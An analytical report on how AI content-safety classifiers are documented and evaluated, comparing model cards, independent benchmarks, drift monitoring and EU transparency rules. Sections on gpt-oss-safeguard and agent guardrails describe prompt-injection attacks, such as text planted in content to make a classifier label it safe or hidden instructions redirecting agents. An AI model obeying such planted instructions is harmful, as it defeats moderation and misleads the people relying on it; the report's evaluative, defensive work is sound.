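Several large developers publish a card or report with each new chat guardrail, so buyers of these tools have more to compare than buyers of CSAM detectors. Seven current examples differ widely in what they cover, and none gives a calibration error, confidence interval or response time in its main text.

### Seven cards side by side

Two of the seven tools apply a fixed list of harms. They are Llama Guard 4, whose card from Meta is reproduced in NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, and the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, whose card comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Two more tools, described in IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), accept either a ready-made list or the customer's own rules. The other three need a policy from the customer. They are described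 in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* and Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*.

| Tool | Policy | Languages | Recall and false positive rate | Results by harm category | Test data | Specific weaknesses | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 fixed categories | Results for English and an average of seven others | Both, with no threshold stated | No | Unnamed in-house set | Yes | Changes since version 3 |
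| Qwen3Guard | Nine fixed categories | 119 supported | None in the text; results are in a chart | None in the text | None in the text | None | None |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | Ready-made or customer's own | English only | F1 and balanced accuracy | No | Named public sets | A few, without figures | Scores for three earlier versions |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Ready-made or customer's own | 12 supported, with averages | False positive rates on three harmless sets, no recall | No | Named public sets | In linked documents | New features, but no earlier scores |
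| gpt-oss-safeguard | Customer's own | Not stated for classification | F1 and accuracy | No | Two public sets, one internal | Two, without figures | Scores for the models it was built from |
| Shieldstral | Customer's own | 12 supported, with averages | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | No | Named public sets | Three, without figures | First version |
| CoPE-B | Customer's own | Optimised for US English | Precision and recall | Seven categories | Internal set | Yes, one with figures | Scores for CoPE-A and advice on switching |

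### Recall hidden behind F1

Llama Guard 4's card is the only one that gives recall and the false positive rate from the same tests in its text. In English, recall is 69% and the false positive rate is 11%. On items with a single image, the figures are 41% and 9%. A buyer can use these figures to predict precision, the share of flags that are correct. If one English reply in a thousand broke the policy, only about one flag in 160 would be correct. The other six cards don't print the figures a buyer would need to check whether their tools do any better.

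Most of the other cards rely on F1, which can make a poor result look respectable. Nemotron 3.5 has an F1 of 0.71 and an accuracy of 55% on MM-SafetyBench, a set of prompts that combine text and images. A model would get those scores if every prompt were harmful and it caught 55% of them. With no harmless prompts there can be no false alarms, so precision is 100% and F1 is 2 × 0.55 / 1.55, or 0.71. Nemotron 3.5 therefore seems to have missed 45% of the harmful prompts.

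NVIDIA estimates false alarms using three datasets that it assumes are entirely harmless. The model flagged 3% of the exam questions, 6% of the questions about scanned documents and 0.1% of the questions about science diagrams. These are easy cases, because little in a science diagram resembles a threat. XSTest is harder, and NVIDIA reports that the model's accuracy and F1 on it are both 0.85. If NVIDIA used all 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, the model must have flagged between 17% and 28% of the safe ones.

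Google's *ShieldGemma model card* reports precision and recall for ShieldGemma 2, an image classifier, on about 500 synthetic examples for each of three policies. It also states what share of each set violated the policy, which lets readers calculate the false positive rate from the reported precision and recall.

| | Sexually explicit | Dangerous content | Violence and gore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating share of the test set | 39% | 67% | 32% |
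| Precision | 87.6% | 95.6% | 80.3% |
| Recall | 89.7% | 91.9% | 90.4% |
| False positive rate (calculated) | 8% | 9% | 10% |

The classifier's measured precision is much higher on dangerous content than on violence, almost entirely because the test sets contain different shares of violating examples. If 67% of the violence set had been violating, precision on that set would have been about 95%.

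A buyer can compare three of the seven cards on ToxicChat, the set of real chatbot prompts, where Shieldstral has an F1 of 84%, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard 80% and Granite Guardian 78% without reasoning. But these tools need a written policy or question, and each developer chose its own. OpenAI describes its ToxicChat policy as a short prompt adapted from internal rules but doesn't print it, and Mistral's card doesn't print the question it used for each test set. A buyer therefore can't tell how much of Shieldstral's four-point lead comes from the model and how much from the wording. Meta leaves out competitors' scores because, it says, their tools follow different policies.

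Mistral's announcement, *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), describes the tool's scores as calibrated, but the card has no figure to support this. An operator who wants to send only uncertain items to moderators would have to measure calibration first.

### Categories and versions

Zentropi is the only one of the seven developers to publish results by harm category, and its card shows how an average can hide a decline in one category. CoPE-B's average F1 is 0.81, up from 0.80 for its predecessor, CoPE-A. On sexual content, though, precision fell from 0.98 to 0.69, which means that false alarms rose from about two to about 45 for every 100 correct flags. A dating site that looked only at the average might have upgraded and left its moderators with many more harmless messages to review. Zentropi points out the drop and says that a better-matched policy can fix it, but gives no results for such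 a policy.

The card doesn't give the number of items in each category, but readers can estimate it. All 18 recall scores for violence match a whole number of items out of 39. The lowest, 0.051, is two out of 39. If the set has only 39 violating items, CoPE-B caught 31 of them, and the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 64% to 89%. CoPE-A has the same recall and an F1 of 0.76 against CoPE-B's 0.75, but that difference is far too small to be meaningful on a set of that size.

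Readers can also check a developer's summary when a card prints old scores beside new ones. IBM Research writes that Granite Guardian 4.1 maintained the safety performance of earlier releases. Without reasoning, its average F1 on ten safety tests is 0.79, down from 0.81 for version 3.3. It gained six points on OpenAI's moderation set and lost five on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot answers. "Maintained" fairly describes the average, but a buyer whose traffic resembles BeaverTails might prefer the older version. Llama Guard 4's recall rose four points in English and fell two in other languages. NVIDIA's card for Nemotron 3.5 describes new features but doesn't give the previous model's scores, so existing customers can't tell from the card whether upgrading will improve detection.

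Zentropi's advice on switching from CoPE-A to CoPE-B is at least as useful as the scores. CoPE-B is more confident on average, so a threshold that worked for CoPE-A may flag a different share of content with CoPE-B, and no error message would alert the operator. The company tells customers to reset their thresholds using a labelled sample of their own traffic.

### Languages and weaknesses

The number of languages on a card is a poor guide to what the developer tested. Qwen's card claims support for 119 languages and dialects, but its text has no results for any of them. Mistral and NVIDIA each list 12 and give averages over multilingual test sets. NVIDIA also discloses that all the human-written prompts in Nemotron 3.5's training data were in English and that it used Google Translate for the other languages. Translated prompts are unlikely to contain much local slang, so an operator should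 test the model on messages that speakers of each language wrote.

IBM states in its card that it trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English. The tool may also work in other languages. In *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the company reports that earlier versions, also trained only on English, came top of a benchmark that included French, German, Italian and Spanish. But a buyer can see from the card that IBM's evidence covers only English, and it is harder to tell what the evidence covers from a list of 119 languages.

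Few entries on weaknesses include the size of the error. Meta warns that it mostly tested Llama Guard 4 on prompts with about three images and that performance may vary with many more. Mistral warns that very long documents can make Shieldstral less reliable. The model can in theory read 256,000 tokens, but Mistral trained it on inputs of no more than 32,000 tokens and recommends staying within that limit. An operator can enforce that limit in software, even without knowing how quickly performance falls beyond it.

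Other entries are too general to use. NVIDIA's card for an earlier tool, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, lists as a known risk that false positives could block legitimate content. NVIDIA more helpfully warns that the multimodal model that preceded Nemotron 3.5 may struggle with synthetic images. A service that hosts AI-generated pictures could test for that before buying.

Perspective's original card was mainly about unfair false alarms, but these seven cards hardly cover them. None has a figure in its main text for how often the tool flags harmless sentences that mention particular groups of people. The bias section of NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* lists "None" under measures taken against unwanted bias. Zentropi writes that its bias evaluation of CoPE-B is still under way and asks users to monitor results across demographic groups. ROOST, which promotes CoPE-B, still lists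 bias among the subjects that the card covers. A reviewer who only checked for a bias heading would count the card's entry as complete.

### The gpt-oss-safeguard report

OpenAI's report needs careful reading because only two of its ten tables cover classification. The other eight cover tests of gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot. OpenAI advises against this use, but anyone can download the model and use it that way, so the company wanted to check that the model would still meet OpenAI's safety standards.

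The chat results measure the model's own answers, not how well it detects unsafe content. The larger model's score of 0.767 for threatening harassment, for example, is the share of test conversations in which its answer was not unsafe, rather than recall. A table covering 14 languages reports accuracy on translated exam questions. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model got 85% right in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that these scores don't directly measure classification, so they can't fill the language row of a coverage grid.

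One of the chat tests is relevant to classification, because someone could add a line to an abusive post telling the classifier to label it safe. In OpenAI's test, a user's message tried to make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The larger version resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the general-purpose gpt-oss models OpenAI built them from. The report has no similar test with instructions placed inside the content being classified, so a buyer should run one.

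These are the main classification results:

| Model | Correct under every policy | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss, larger | 32.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool | 52.2% | 81.3% |

For the first column, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about all of them. The larger model's score of 46.3% could therefore reflect much higher accuracy on each policy, but the report leaves out how many policies there were. If the errors were independent, the model would be right about 86% of the time on each of five policies, or about 93% on each of ten. The report also leaves out the text of the policies and how many of the errors were misses.

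The table does help with choosing between the two sizes. The smaller version does nearly as well as the larger one on the first test and slightly better on ToxicChat, so a buyer with limited computing power has little reason to start with the larger one. The table also shows that the extra training was worthwhile, since the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scores 14 points higher than the larger gpt-oss on the first test.

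### Closed tools

Companies also run classifiers whose weights they don't release. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner is one, and its decisions affect users who can't test it. In its best published result on several policies at once, it got at least one policy wrong on almost half of the items.

Even a much better score would not show how well OpenAI's products are protected, because Safety Reasoner checks only what the company's faster classifiers select. If the first stage caught 80% of violations and Safety Reasoner caught 90% of those, the two together would catch only 72%. OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, and steps in afterwards if it finds something unsafe. A system card should give the recall of the whole chain and how long unsafe content can stay visible before the company acts.

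Buyers of business software may get much less information. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian Model Card* covers a guardrail that checks for offensive content and prompt injection, which is text written to hijack an AI system's instructions. It names the guardrail's two models, Virtue AI's VirtueGuard-Text-Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but omits test results, languages covered, thresholds and limitations. Instead, it describes the design, saying for example that "multiple normalization layers" keep performance stable on adversarial inputs. Normalisation layers are standard in modern language models, including ones that attackers fool easily.

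The model names are still useful because a reviewer can look up gpt-oss-120b in OpenAI's report and find an F1 of 77% on ToxicChat, slightly below that of the version trained for classification. But ServiceNow may use a different policy than OpenAI did, and the report has no classification result for prompt injection.

ServiceNow also doesn't explain how it combines the two models' outputs, which could greatly change the results. Suppose each model has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and their errors are independent. If the guardrail flags an item when either model does, it catches 96% of violations and wrongly flags almost 10% of harmless items. If it flags an item only when both do, it catches 64% and wrongly flags 0.25%. A customer couldn't tell which of these guardrails it was buying even from complete cards for both models, so it should ask ServiceNow for results from the finished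 product.

### Surveys of model cards in general

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found similar gaps in 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Developers had filled in a training section in 74.3% of the cards, but a limitations section in only 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Just over a quarter of the evaluation sections contained results, which suggests that only about 4% of all the cards had performance figures there. Most of those figures were averages over a whole test set.

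Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were better. Of these, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. But 89% of those limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model was not for production use. Such disclaimers may protect the developer, but they don't help an operator decide what to change.

In 2026, Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields for 75.2% of popular open models. They report that many of the entries were warnings like "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer tested the model or when it failed. The 75.2% isn't comparable with the 17.4% found by Liang and colleagues, who searched specifically for sections on limitations in a collection that included thousands of obscure models.

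The two studies also seem to disagree about whether more popular models have better cards. Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how often a card used safety terms, while who developed the model mattered much more. Both findings can be true, because the most popular models may have better cards than the average model even if the top ten have no better cards than the next hundred. For a buyer, a developer's past cards are probably a better guide to its new one than download counts.

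*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) covers far more cards, nearly 460,000, and extracts about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk from them. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and safety. They paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in records of real incidents.

None of these surveys separates guardrails from other models, so the share of guardrail cards with a usable entry on weaknesses is unknown. Four of the seven cards compared here have a section headed "Limitations" or similar, a much higher share than the 17.4% in 2022. But the seven come from well-known developers and are too few to represent the rest.

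A survey of guardrail cards would have to look for the entries that reviewers use, such as recall for each category and the conditions in which the tool fails. Running the same surveys on guardrails alone would not be enough. Chae and colleagues, for example, counted safety terms, including ones about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Llama Guard 4's card would score well on that count just by listing the harms the model is supposed to detect.

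## Can a reviewer trust the numbers, and for how long?

A correctly calculated score on a model card can still mislead buyers about how the tool will perform. The tool may have seen the test items in training, the labels may follow somebody else's policy, or the developer may have picked the threshold or prompt that suited the test. Even a score with none of these problems describes one version of the tool on one sample of content, so it goes out of date.

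### Why a correct score can mislead

Contamination is overlap between a model's training data and its test data. Suppose 40% of the violations in the test set were also in the training data, and the tool catches 99% of those but only 70% of new ones. The card would report a recall of about 82% (0.4 × 99 + 0.6 × 70), but a buyer whose users write new messages would get 70%. An extreme case is the attack detector in *GuardNet* that went from a perfect score to zero on newer data. In a milder form of contamination, no item repeats, but the training and test items come from the same source. The Allen Institute for AI built both the classifier WildGuard and the test set WildGuardTest, so WildGuard may have an advantage on that test that it won't have on a buyer's traffic.

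Label mapping is the rule for converting a dataset's labels and a tool's outputs into "safe" and "unsafe", and it can determine which tool ranks first. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 tools, including Qwen3Guard, which labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". They counted "controversial" as unsafe, and Qwen3Guard ranked first with a recall of 84%. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard would have ranked tenth with a recall of 47%. On a website that blocks only content labelled "unsafe", recall should be closer to 47%.

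The dataset's labels matter just as much. Most of the test items in that study came with toxicity scores from Perspective, and Harsh and colleagues treated an item as unsafe if any of seven scores was above 0.5. Qwen3Guard's precision was 69% at that cut-off, but the same verdicts would have given a precision of 96.5% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 34% at 0.7.

A threshold chosen on the test set also flatters the tool, so the developer should choose it on one set of labelled items and measure performance on another. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses a standard rule for this. To keep the share of missed violations below a limit δ, the developer sorts n violating items by score and sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest, where

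k = (n + 1) × δ, rounded down

With 99 violating items and a 5% limit on missed violations, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. With fewer than 19 items, the tool must flag everything to guarantee that limit. Ray applied the rule to 23 AI models judging instructions to AI agents, choosing thresholds on half of a set of 35 violations. None of the models could meet a 5% limit without blocking every instruction. At a 10% limit, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of the remaining violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. A model card's claim of a low miss rate deserves suspicion if it is based on a few dozen examples.

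The prompt template, the fixed text that software wraps around each item before the model reads it, can also change the result. Ray tested three wordings of the instruction to the judges on the same items. The AUC of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.65, while that of Gemma 2 9B varied by only about 0.03. These are general-purpose models, and a trained classifier may be steadier. But an integrator who replaces the developer's template should assume the card's figures no longer apply until a test shows otherwise.

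### Recording where a score came from

Mozilla.ai's guardrail library, any-guardrail, stores these details with each score. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* includes a sample record for a prompt injection detector made by the company deepset.

| What the record holds | Value in the sample | Mistake it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Published by the developer | Taking a developer's own figure for an independent one |
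| Dataset and version | Test portion of deepset's prompt-injection data | Comparing scores from two releases of the same dataset |
| Label mapping | "Injection" counts as positive | Comparing tools tested under different definitions |
| Metric | F1 | Listing an AUC in a column of F1 scores |
| Threshold rule | Fixed at 0.5 | Comparing a fixed threshold with the best one on the test set |
| Testing program | The developer's model card | Comparing results from different software |
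| Contamination | Yes, deepset trained on this dataset | Treating familiar items as new ones |

The library shows a missing score as a dash, not a zero, so readers don't mistake an untested tool for a bad one. It also separates figures that Mozilla.ai measured itself from those it copied from a developer's page.

The record has two gaps. The library doesn't require contamination status to match before it compares two scores, so a contaminated score can appear in the same column as a clean one, and readers have to check the flag themselves. The record also has no separate entry for the prompt template. Two developers could each publish an F1 on the same dataset, both labeled "published: model card", even if they had used very different prompts. Adding the exact prompt, or a link to it, would fix this.

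A developer could print the same details beside every score on a card. This would add one line per result, and most of the information is already in the developer's test scripts.

### What independent tests found

Harsh and colleagues, who work at the AI company Domyn, tested 14 models, none of them Domyn's, on 79,331 prompts from four public datasets. Of these prompts, 55% were unsafe. Qwen3Guard, with four billion parameters, had the highest recall, catching 84% of the unsafe prompts. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75% of them, so size was a poor guide to recall. Llama Guard 4 missed 67%, and a hate-speech classifier called MetaHateBERT missed 84%.

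Harsh and colleagues ranked the tools by recall alone, which makes the ranking less useful than it looks. A tool that flagged every prompt would have ranked first, with 100% recall, and its F1 of 71% would have been higher than that of eight of the 14 tools. Qwen3Guard had high recall, but it also flagged 46% of the harmless prompts, which few products could tolerate.

Independent results need checking too. The precision figures in the paper's main results imply that Llama Guard 4 flagged about 11% of harmless prompts, but the paper's breakdown of verdicts implies 27%. The two sets of figures disagree for every tool except Qwen3Guard. The recall figures are consistent throughout, so they are safer to use.

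A reviewer should then ask whether the test labels match what each tool was built to detect. About 85% of the prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, the dataset with Perspective's scores. For those prompts, the test measured how often each tool agreed with Perspective, even if Perspective was wrong. The effect is clear in recall by category.

| Tool | Violence | Self-harm | Harassment | Profanity |
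|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 98% | 98% | 78% | 76% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 81% | 82% | 19% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 37% | 61% | 23% | 9% |
| EthicalEye | 19% | 42% | 90% | 92% |

EthicalEye, a small classifier, did best of all 14 on profanity and harassment and very badly on violence. Harsh and colleagues suggest that it relies on keywords and misses implicit harm. That may be true, but the violence and self-harm prompts came mainly from datasets with other kinds of labels, so a difference between datasets could look like a difference between harms. Llama Guard 4 did well on violence and badly on profanity and harassment. Meta's list of harms has no category for profanity, so by its own policy Llama Guard 4 was right to pass most of the profanity prompts. But it also caught only 33% of hate speech and 30% of sexual content, both of which Meta lists, so the policy doesn't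 justify all its misses.

Two of the tools have figures from their developers to set beside these.

| Tool | Developer's figure | Harsh and colleagues' figure | Differences between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 69% recall in English | 33% recall | Meta screened chatbot responses and used its own policy; Harsh and colleagues screened prompts |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | F1 of 80% on ToxicChat | F1 of 38% | OpenAI wrote a policy for ToxicChat, where people had labelled the prompts |

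Neither gap proves that a developer's figure is wrong, because the tests differ in many ways. But a buyer who had planned staffing around 69% recall would want to know that another defensible test gave half that. When the gap is this wide, testing the tool on a few hundred labelled items from the buyer's own service is more useful than either figure.

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis ran a broader set of tools on 7,232 prompts (5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest). It concluded that no single guardrail is best, since some tools catch more harmful prompts but also block more harmless ones. The firm tested only prompts, so the results don't show how the tools would do on chatbot answers.

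NVIDIA was a partner in that test, which included four of its model families. Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently, and it published every prompt it used, so a competitor can repeat the test and challenge the results. The policies given to the models could have affected their scores. NVIDIA's models ran with NVIDIA's own templates. Gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma need a written policy, and Artificial Analysis wrote a different one for each. Granite Guardian's policy covers jailbreak attempts, but gpt-oss-safeguard's doesn't mention them. ShieldGemma's covers more than the four categories Google advertises for it. Gpt-oss-safeguard's policy also treats a request for a steamy scene between consenting adults as safe. If ToxicChat's labellers had marked such requests as toxic, the model would have lost points for following its instructions. None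 of this shows bias towards NVIDIA, but small differences in score between these tools and NVIDIA's shouldn't decide a purchase.

### When the test is about something else

A tool that checks AI agents can catch far fewer violations when the violations change. Ray tested Llama Guard 3 on 60 hand-picked agent actions, such as emails and payments, and it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the harmless actions. On instructions from AgentDojo, a public test of AI agents, it flagged 54% of the 35 malicious instructions and 10% of the 97 ordinary user requests. With only 35 malicious instructions, the 95% interval around the 54% runs from about 38% to 70%, which is still well below 85%.

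Meta trained Llama Guard 3 to recognise harmful content, but an instruction planted by an attacker often contains none. A request to send money to an account is ordinary if the user made it, but an attack if it was hidden in a web page the agent was reading. AgentDojo's labels depend on where an instruction came from, which the text alone may not reveal.

Ray tested classifiers on 123 pairs of identical actions. In each pair, the instruction for one action came from the user and the instruction for the other came from untrusted outside material. A model that saw only the action could do no better than guess which one was unauthorised. When Ray included the source, a model with seven billion parameters gave the unauthorised action a higher risk score in 116 pairs, but a model with three billion parameters gave both actions the same score in 108 pairs. An operator therefore has to pass the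 source of each instruction to the classifier and check that the classifier uses it.

Fixed test items are also less informative about agents, because an agent may try something else after a guardrail blocks it. Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a guardrail based on the three-billion-parameter model. The planted instruction succeeded only without the guardrail in 34 tasks and only with it in five. The guardrail helped overall, but in a larger run it also blocked 78% of the agent's attempted actions. Gemma 2 9B, one of the better judges on fixed instructions, made no clear difference in a running agent. On banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of actions but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 in 144 runs. A buyer of an agent guardrail should ask for results from complete runs, including how many ordinary tasks the agent still finished.

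### Tests that outsiders can't run freely

Anyone with a graphics processor can repeat the tests above, but hardly anyone can run such tests on tools that detect child sexual abuse material. François and colleagues call it an "open secret" that no one can say how well child-safety algorithms work. They also say that missing technical information about these tools has halted a number of child-safety programmes in the EU.

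The UK government funded five prototypes meant to protect children on services with end-to-end encryption, where the company running the service can't read messages. It then asked REPHRAIN, a national research centre on privacy and online harm, to evaluate them. Peersman, Tomas Llanos and colleagues (2023) describe the result in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention and Detection Tools* as the first independent, public evaluation of automated industry tools for online child protection. According to REPHRAIN's *Evaluation Report* page, the team consulted the public on its criteria, which cover security, fairness, transparency and human rights as well as performance. For each prototype, the team recorded which measures the developer had in place to meet each criterion and gave advice where measures were missing.

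A buyer can learn from such an audit whether a developer has tested for bias, which no accuracy figure would show, but the audit doesn't replace measuring recall on a common set of images. The evaluation also covered prototypes, which a company might change a good deal before selling.

François and colleagues suggest a closed test server, which could supply the common measurement. Developers couldn't train on test items they never saw, and every tool would be scored against the same labels. The operator would still have to limit how often developers submit. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a tool, all with a true recall of 80%, and the server tests each on 1,000 violating images. If the versions' errors are independent, the best result will be about 82.4% by luck alone. The operator could publish every submission, or keep a second set of images for a final test. It would also need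 to add recent material regularly, because a tool could do well on old photographs and badly on new AI-generated images.

On 10 November 2026, ROOST announced an independent study of how accurate CSAM detection tools are. Rebecca Portnoff, its first scientific fellow, leads the work, which is meant to find performance gaps and produce a practical guide to evaluating tools. ROOST links the study to the shared benchmarks that OpenAI called for in its card. ROOST is well placed to get developers to cooperate, but Google and OpenAI, which both make CSAM classifiers, helped to found it. How far reviewers can trust the results will depend partly on who chose the test images, whether developers could withdraw poor results, and whether the study names the tools.

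### How a good figure goes out of date

A figure that was correct when measured can later become wrong. The developer may release a new version, and customers of a hosted tool may not notice the change unless their software records the version with each verdict. An operator may edit the policy or move the threshold. The traffic may also change while the tool and its settings stay the same.

A change in the mix of violations can change overall recall. Harsh and colleagues measured Llama Guard 4's recall at 81% for violence and 33% for hate speech. On a service where 80% of violations are violent and 20% are hateful, overall recall would be about 71%. If an election campaign reversed those proportions, it would fall to about 43%. The card's results by category would still be accurate, and the operator could use them to predict the drop if someone noticed that the mix had changed.

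### Estimating errors after launch

Missed violations are hard to notice because they don't appear among the flags. Sandoval and Topcu propose a method called Regime-Conditional Verification to estimate them without labelling all the traffic.

The operator first labels a set of examples under its own policy and runs them through the classifier. It then trains two very small models, called probes, on the numbers inside the classifier when it reaches a verdict. One probe estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. This can work because a classifier built on a large language model often represents more about a message than it uses in its verdict.

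After launch, the operator averages the probes' error estimates. Suppose a classifier passes 900 messages, with an average estimated error of 2%, and flags 100, with an average of 30%. That implies 18 misses and 30 false alarms, so about 95% of verdicts are right. The classifier would have caught 70 of 88 violations, a recall of about 80%. The accuracy of these figures depends on how well the probes are calibrated for current traffic.

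The operator can also use the probes to reverse verdicts that are probably wrong. For Llama Guard 3 on one dataset, doing so raised agreement with the policy from 86% to 93% and caught 70% of the violations the classifier had missed, but false alarms rose from 5% to 8% of harmless items. On a second dataset, it caught 35% of the missed violations and reduced false alarms.

To test whether the method detects new kinds of content, Sandoval and Topcu left one category of harm out of the probes' training and slowly mixed it into the traffic, up to a share of 30%. They did this ten times for each of ten categories. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of traffic. At the rate they added it, roughly 400 of its items would have gone through by then. The monitor also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs where nothing had changed.

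A simpler monitor that tracks the classifier's own scores did about as well. It also detected all 100 changes, at a share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the 90 unchanged runs. An operator who only wants a warning may not need the probes.

The probes' main advantage is that the operator can update them without retraining the classifier. After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labelled 300 items at a time, up to 1,200, and updated the probes. This kept performance within five percentage points of the earlier standard in 79 of 100 cases. In the other 21, operators would have to retrain the classifier. Updating the probes often improved recall only slightly, with a median gain of 1.4 points.

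The monitor can also miss new categories. In five longer tests, Sandoval and Topcu introduced several new categories one after another and reset the monitor after each repair. Two of the tests ended with a new category that set off no alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labelled any content, so there was no way to tell whether the new content was doing harm.

The method needs access to the classifier's internals, which rules out most hosted tools. Sandoval and Topcu tested it on English exchanges with a single prompt and response, and they simulated the changes in traffic. GPT-5 Nano assigned the "correct" labels by applying a written policy, although the gains largely held against human labels. An operator who adopts the method should still have people label a random sample regularly, even when no alarm has sounded.

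### What should force an update

Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to update a card with every release. That isn't enough for a safety tool, because some changes that make a figure unreliable happen where the developer can't see them. It would make sense for the developer to maintain the card and for the operator to keep a record for its own guardrail.

| Change | Who can see it | What to measure again |
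|---|---|---|
| New model version or default threshold | Developer | Every figure on the card, with the old version's results beside it |
| New prompt template or output format | Developer or integrator | Recall, false positive rate and the share of unreadable answers |
| Edited policy | Operator | Results on test items that people have relabelled under the new policy |
| New country, age group or product feature | Operator | Recall and false positive rate on a fresh sample |
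| Serious miss, or a weakness that outsiders report | Either | The affected category or language |
| Discovery that test items were in the training data | Developer | The affected scores, on new items |

An operator should also set a limit in advance, such as a five-point fall in recall, that triggers an investigation. The sample must be large enough to detect such a fall. In Sandoval and Topcu's tests, a check on 300 labelled items measured recall with a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of three to seven points, so a five-point fall could easily go unnoticed. With 400 violating items and a recall of 80%, the standard error is two points.

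Finding 400 violations is expensive where they are rare. But the operator shouldn't save money by labelling only items with uncertain scores, because Sandoval and Topcu found that missed violations often have confident "safe" scores.

Each card should give the date of the tests as well as the date of publication. A reviewer can then tell whether a developer has put old results on a new card.

### Cards written by machines

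Frequent updates take time, so developers could hand some of the writing to a language model. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested this on 48 popular models that already had long, detailed cards. They removed the cards, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and any research papers, and asked it to write new cards with a citation for every fact.

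A jury of language models judged 26 of the 48 new cards entirely correct, and most of the others had an error in only one section. About 60% of the errors were details that didn't match the cited source, such as the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% were guesses that no source supported. The jury may have been lenient, because one member, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was judging its own work. Toma and colleagues didn't check the verdicts by hand.

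Fifteen of the machine-written cards gave a decision threshold, an important detail for safety tools, compared with only three of the originals. But 15 of the machine-written cards had no performance measures, up from seven, and 12 had no caveats, up from three, so a reviewer using them would miss some of the warnings.

Toma and colleagues also asked a model to rearrange the original cards under standard headings without adding anything. The model kept a median of 94% of the information, but less than half in the worst case. It invented material in about 10% of sections, most often in those on ethics and intended users. It tended to add user groups, such as businesses and educators, that the developer hadn't named. For a CSAM classifier, an invented list of users could suggest that people with no training in reviewing such images may use it.

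In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 2,541 sets of documents about models and datasets. The best language model left out 21% of the entries that a full model card should contain. Giving it more source files barely helped, so the information was often there and the model failed to use it. Across all the language models, entries on ethics and maintenance were the worst, with fewer than half filled in. The reference cards in this test were also largely machine-written, although people who rated a sample found them fairly good. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to review.

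Neither study looked specifically at safety tools, where the most useful entries are measurements. For every release, a language model can copy a recall figure from a test log, along with the dataset version, threshold and prompt. If nobody has tested the tool in Thai, the entry for Thai should be blank, and a developer who uses a language model to write the card should check that the model hasn't filled it in.

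## What does the law require makers and users of safety tools to document?

No general rule in the European Union or the United States requires the developer of a safety classifier to publish a model card, but several laws require particular companies to record some of the same facts, depending on where they use the tool. A social network in the EU has to publish error rates for its automated moderation, while a company that puts the same classifier in an ordinary chatbot may have no duty to document it.

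### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services that carry or host other people's content to report on their moderation at least once a year. Services that moderate automatically must describe the tools and their precise purposes, give indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error, and list any safeguards. Most small companies are exempt. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months and break their accuracy figures down by official EU language.

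Companies used to choose the format of their transparency reports. The European Commission introduced a standard template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which applies to data from July 2025 onwards. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), the first reports in the new format were due in late February 2026. The largest platforms had to publish a second round by the end of August, and other services must publish their first full-year reports by the end of February 2027.

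Companies enter accuracy, precision and recall in the template, with separate rows for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. They use free-text fields of up to 5,000 characters to explain how they calculated these figures and, where possible, how errors vary between groups of people or types of product. They must also report how much violating content users are exposed to, for example as a share of all views, which is a rough guide to prevalence.

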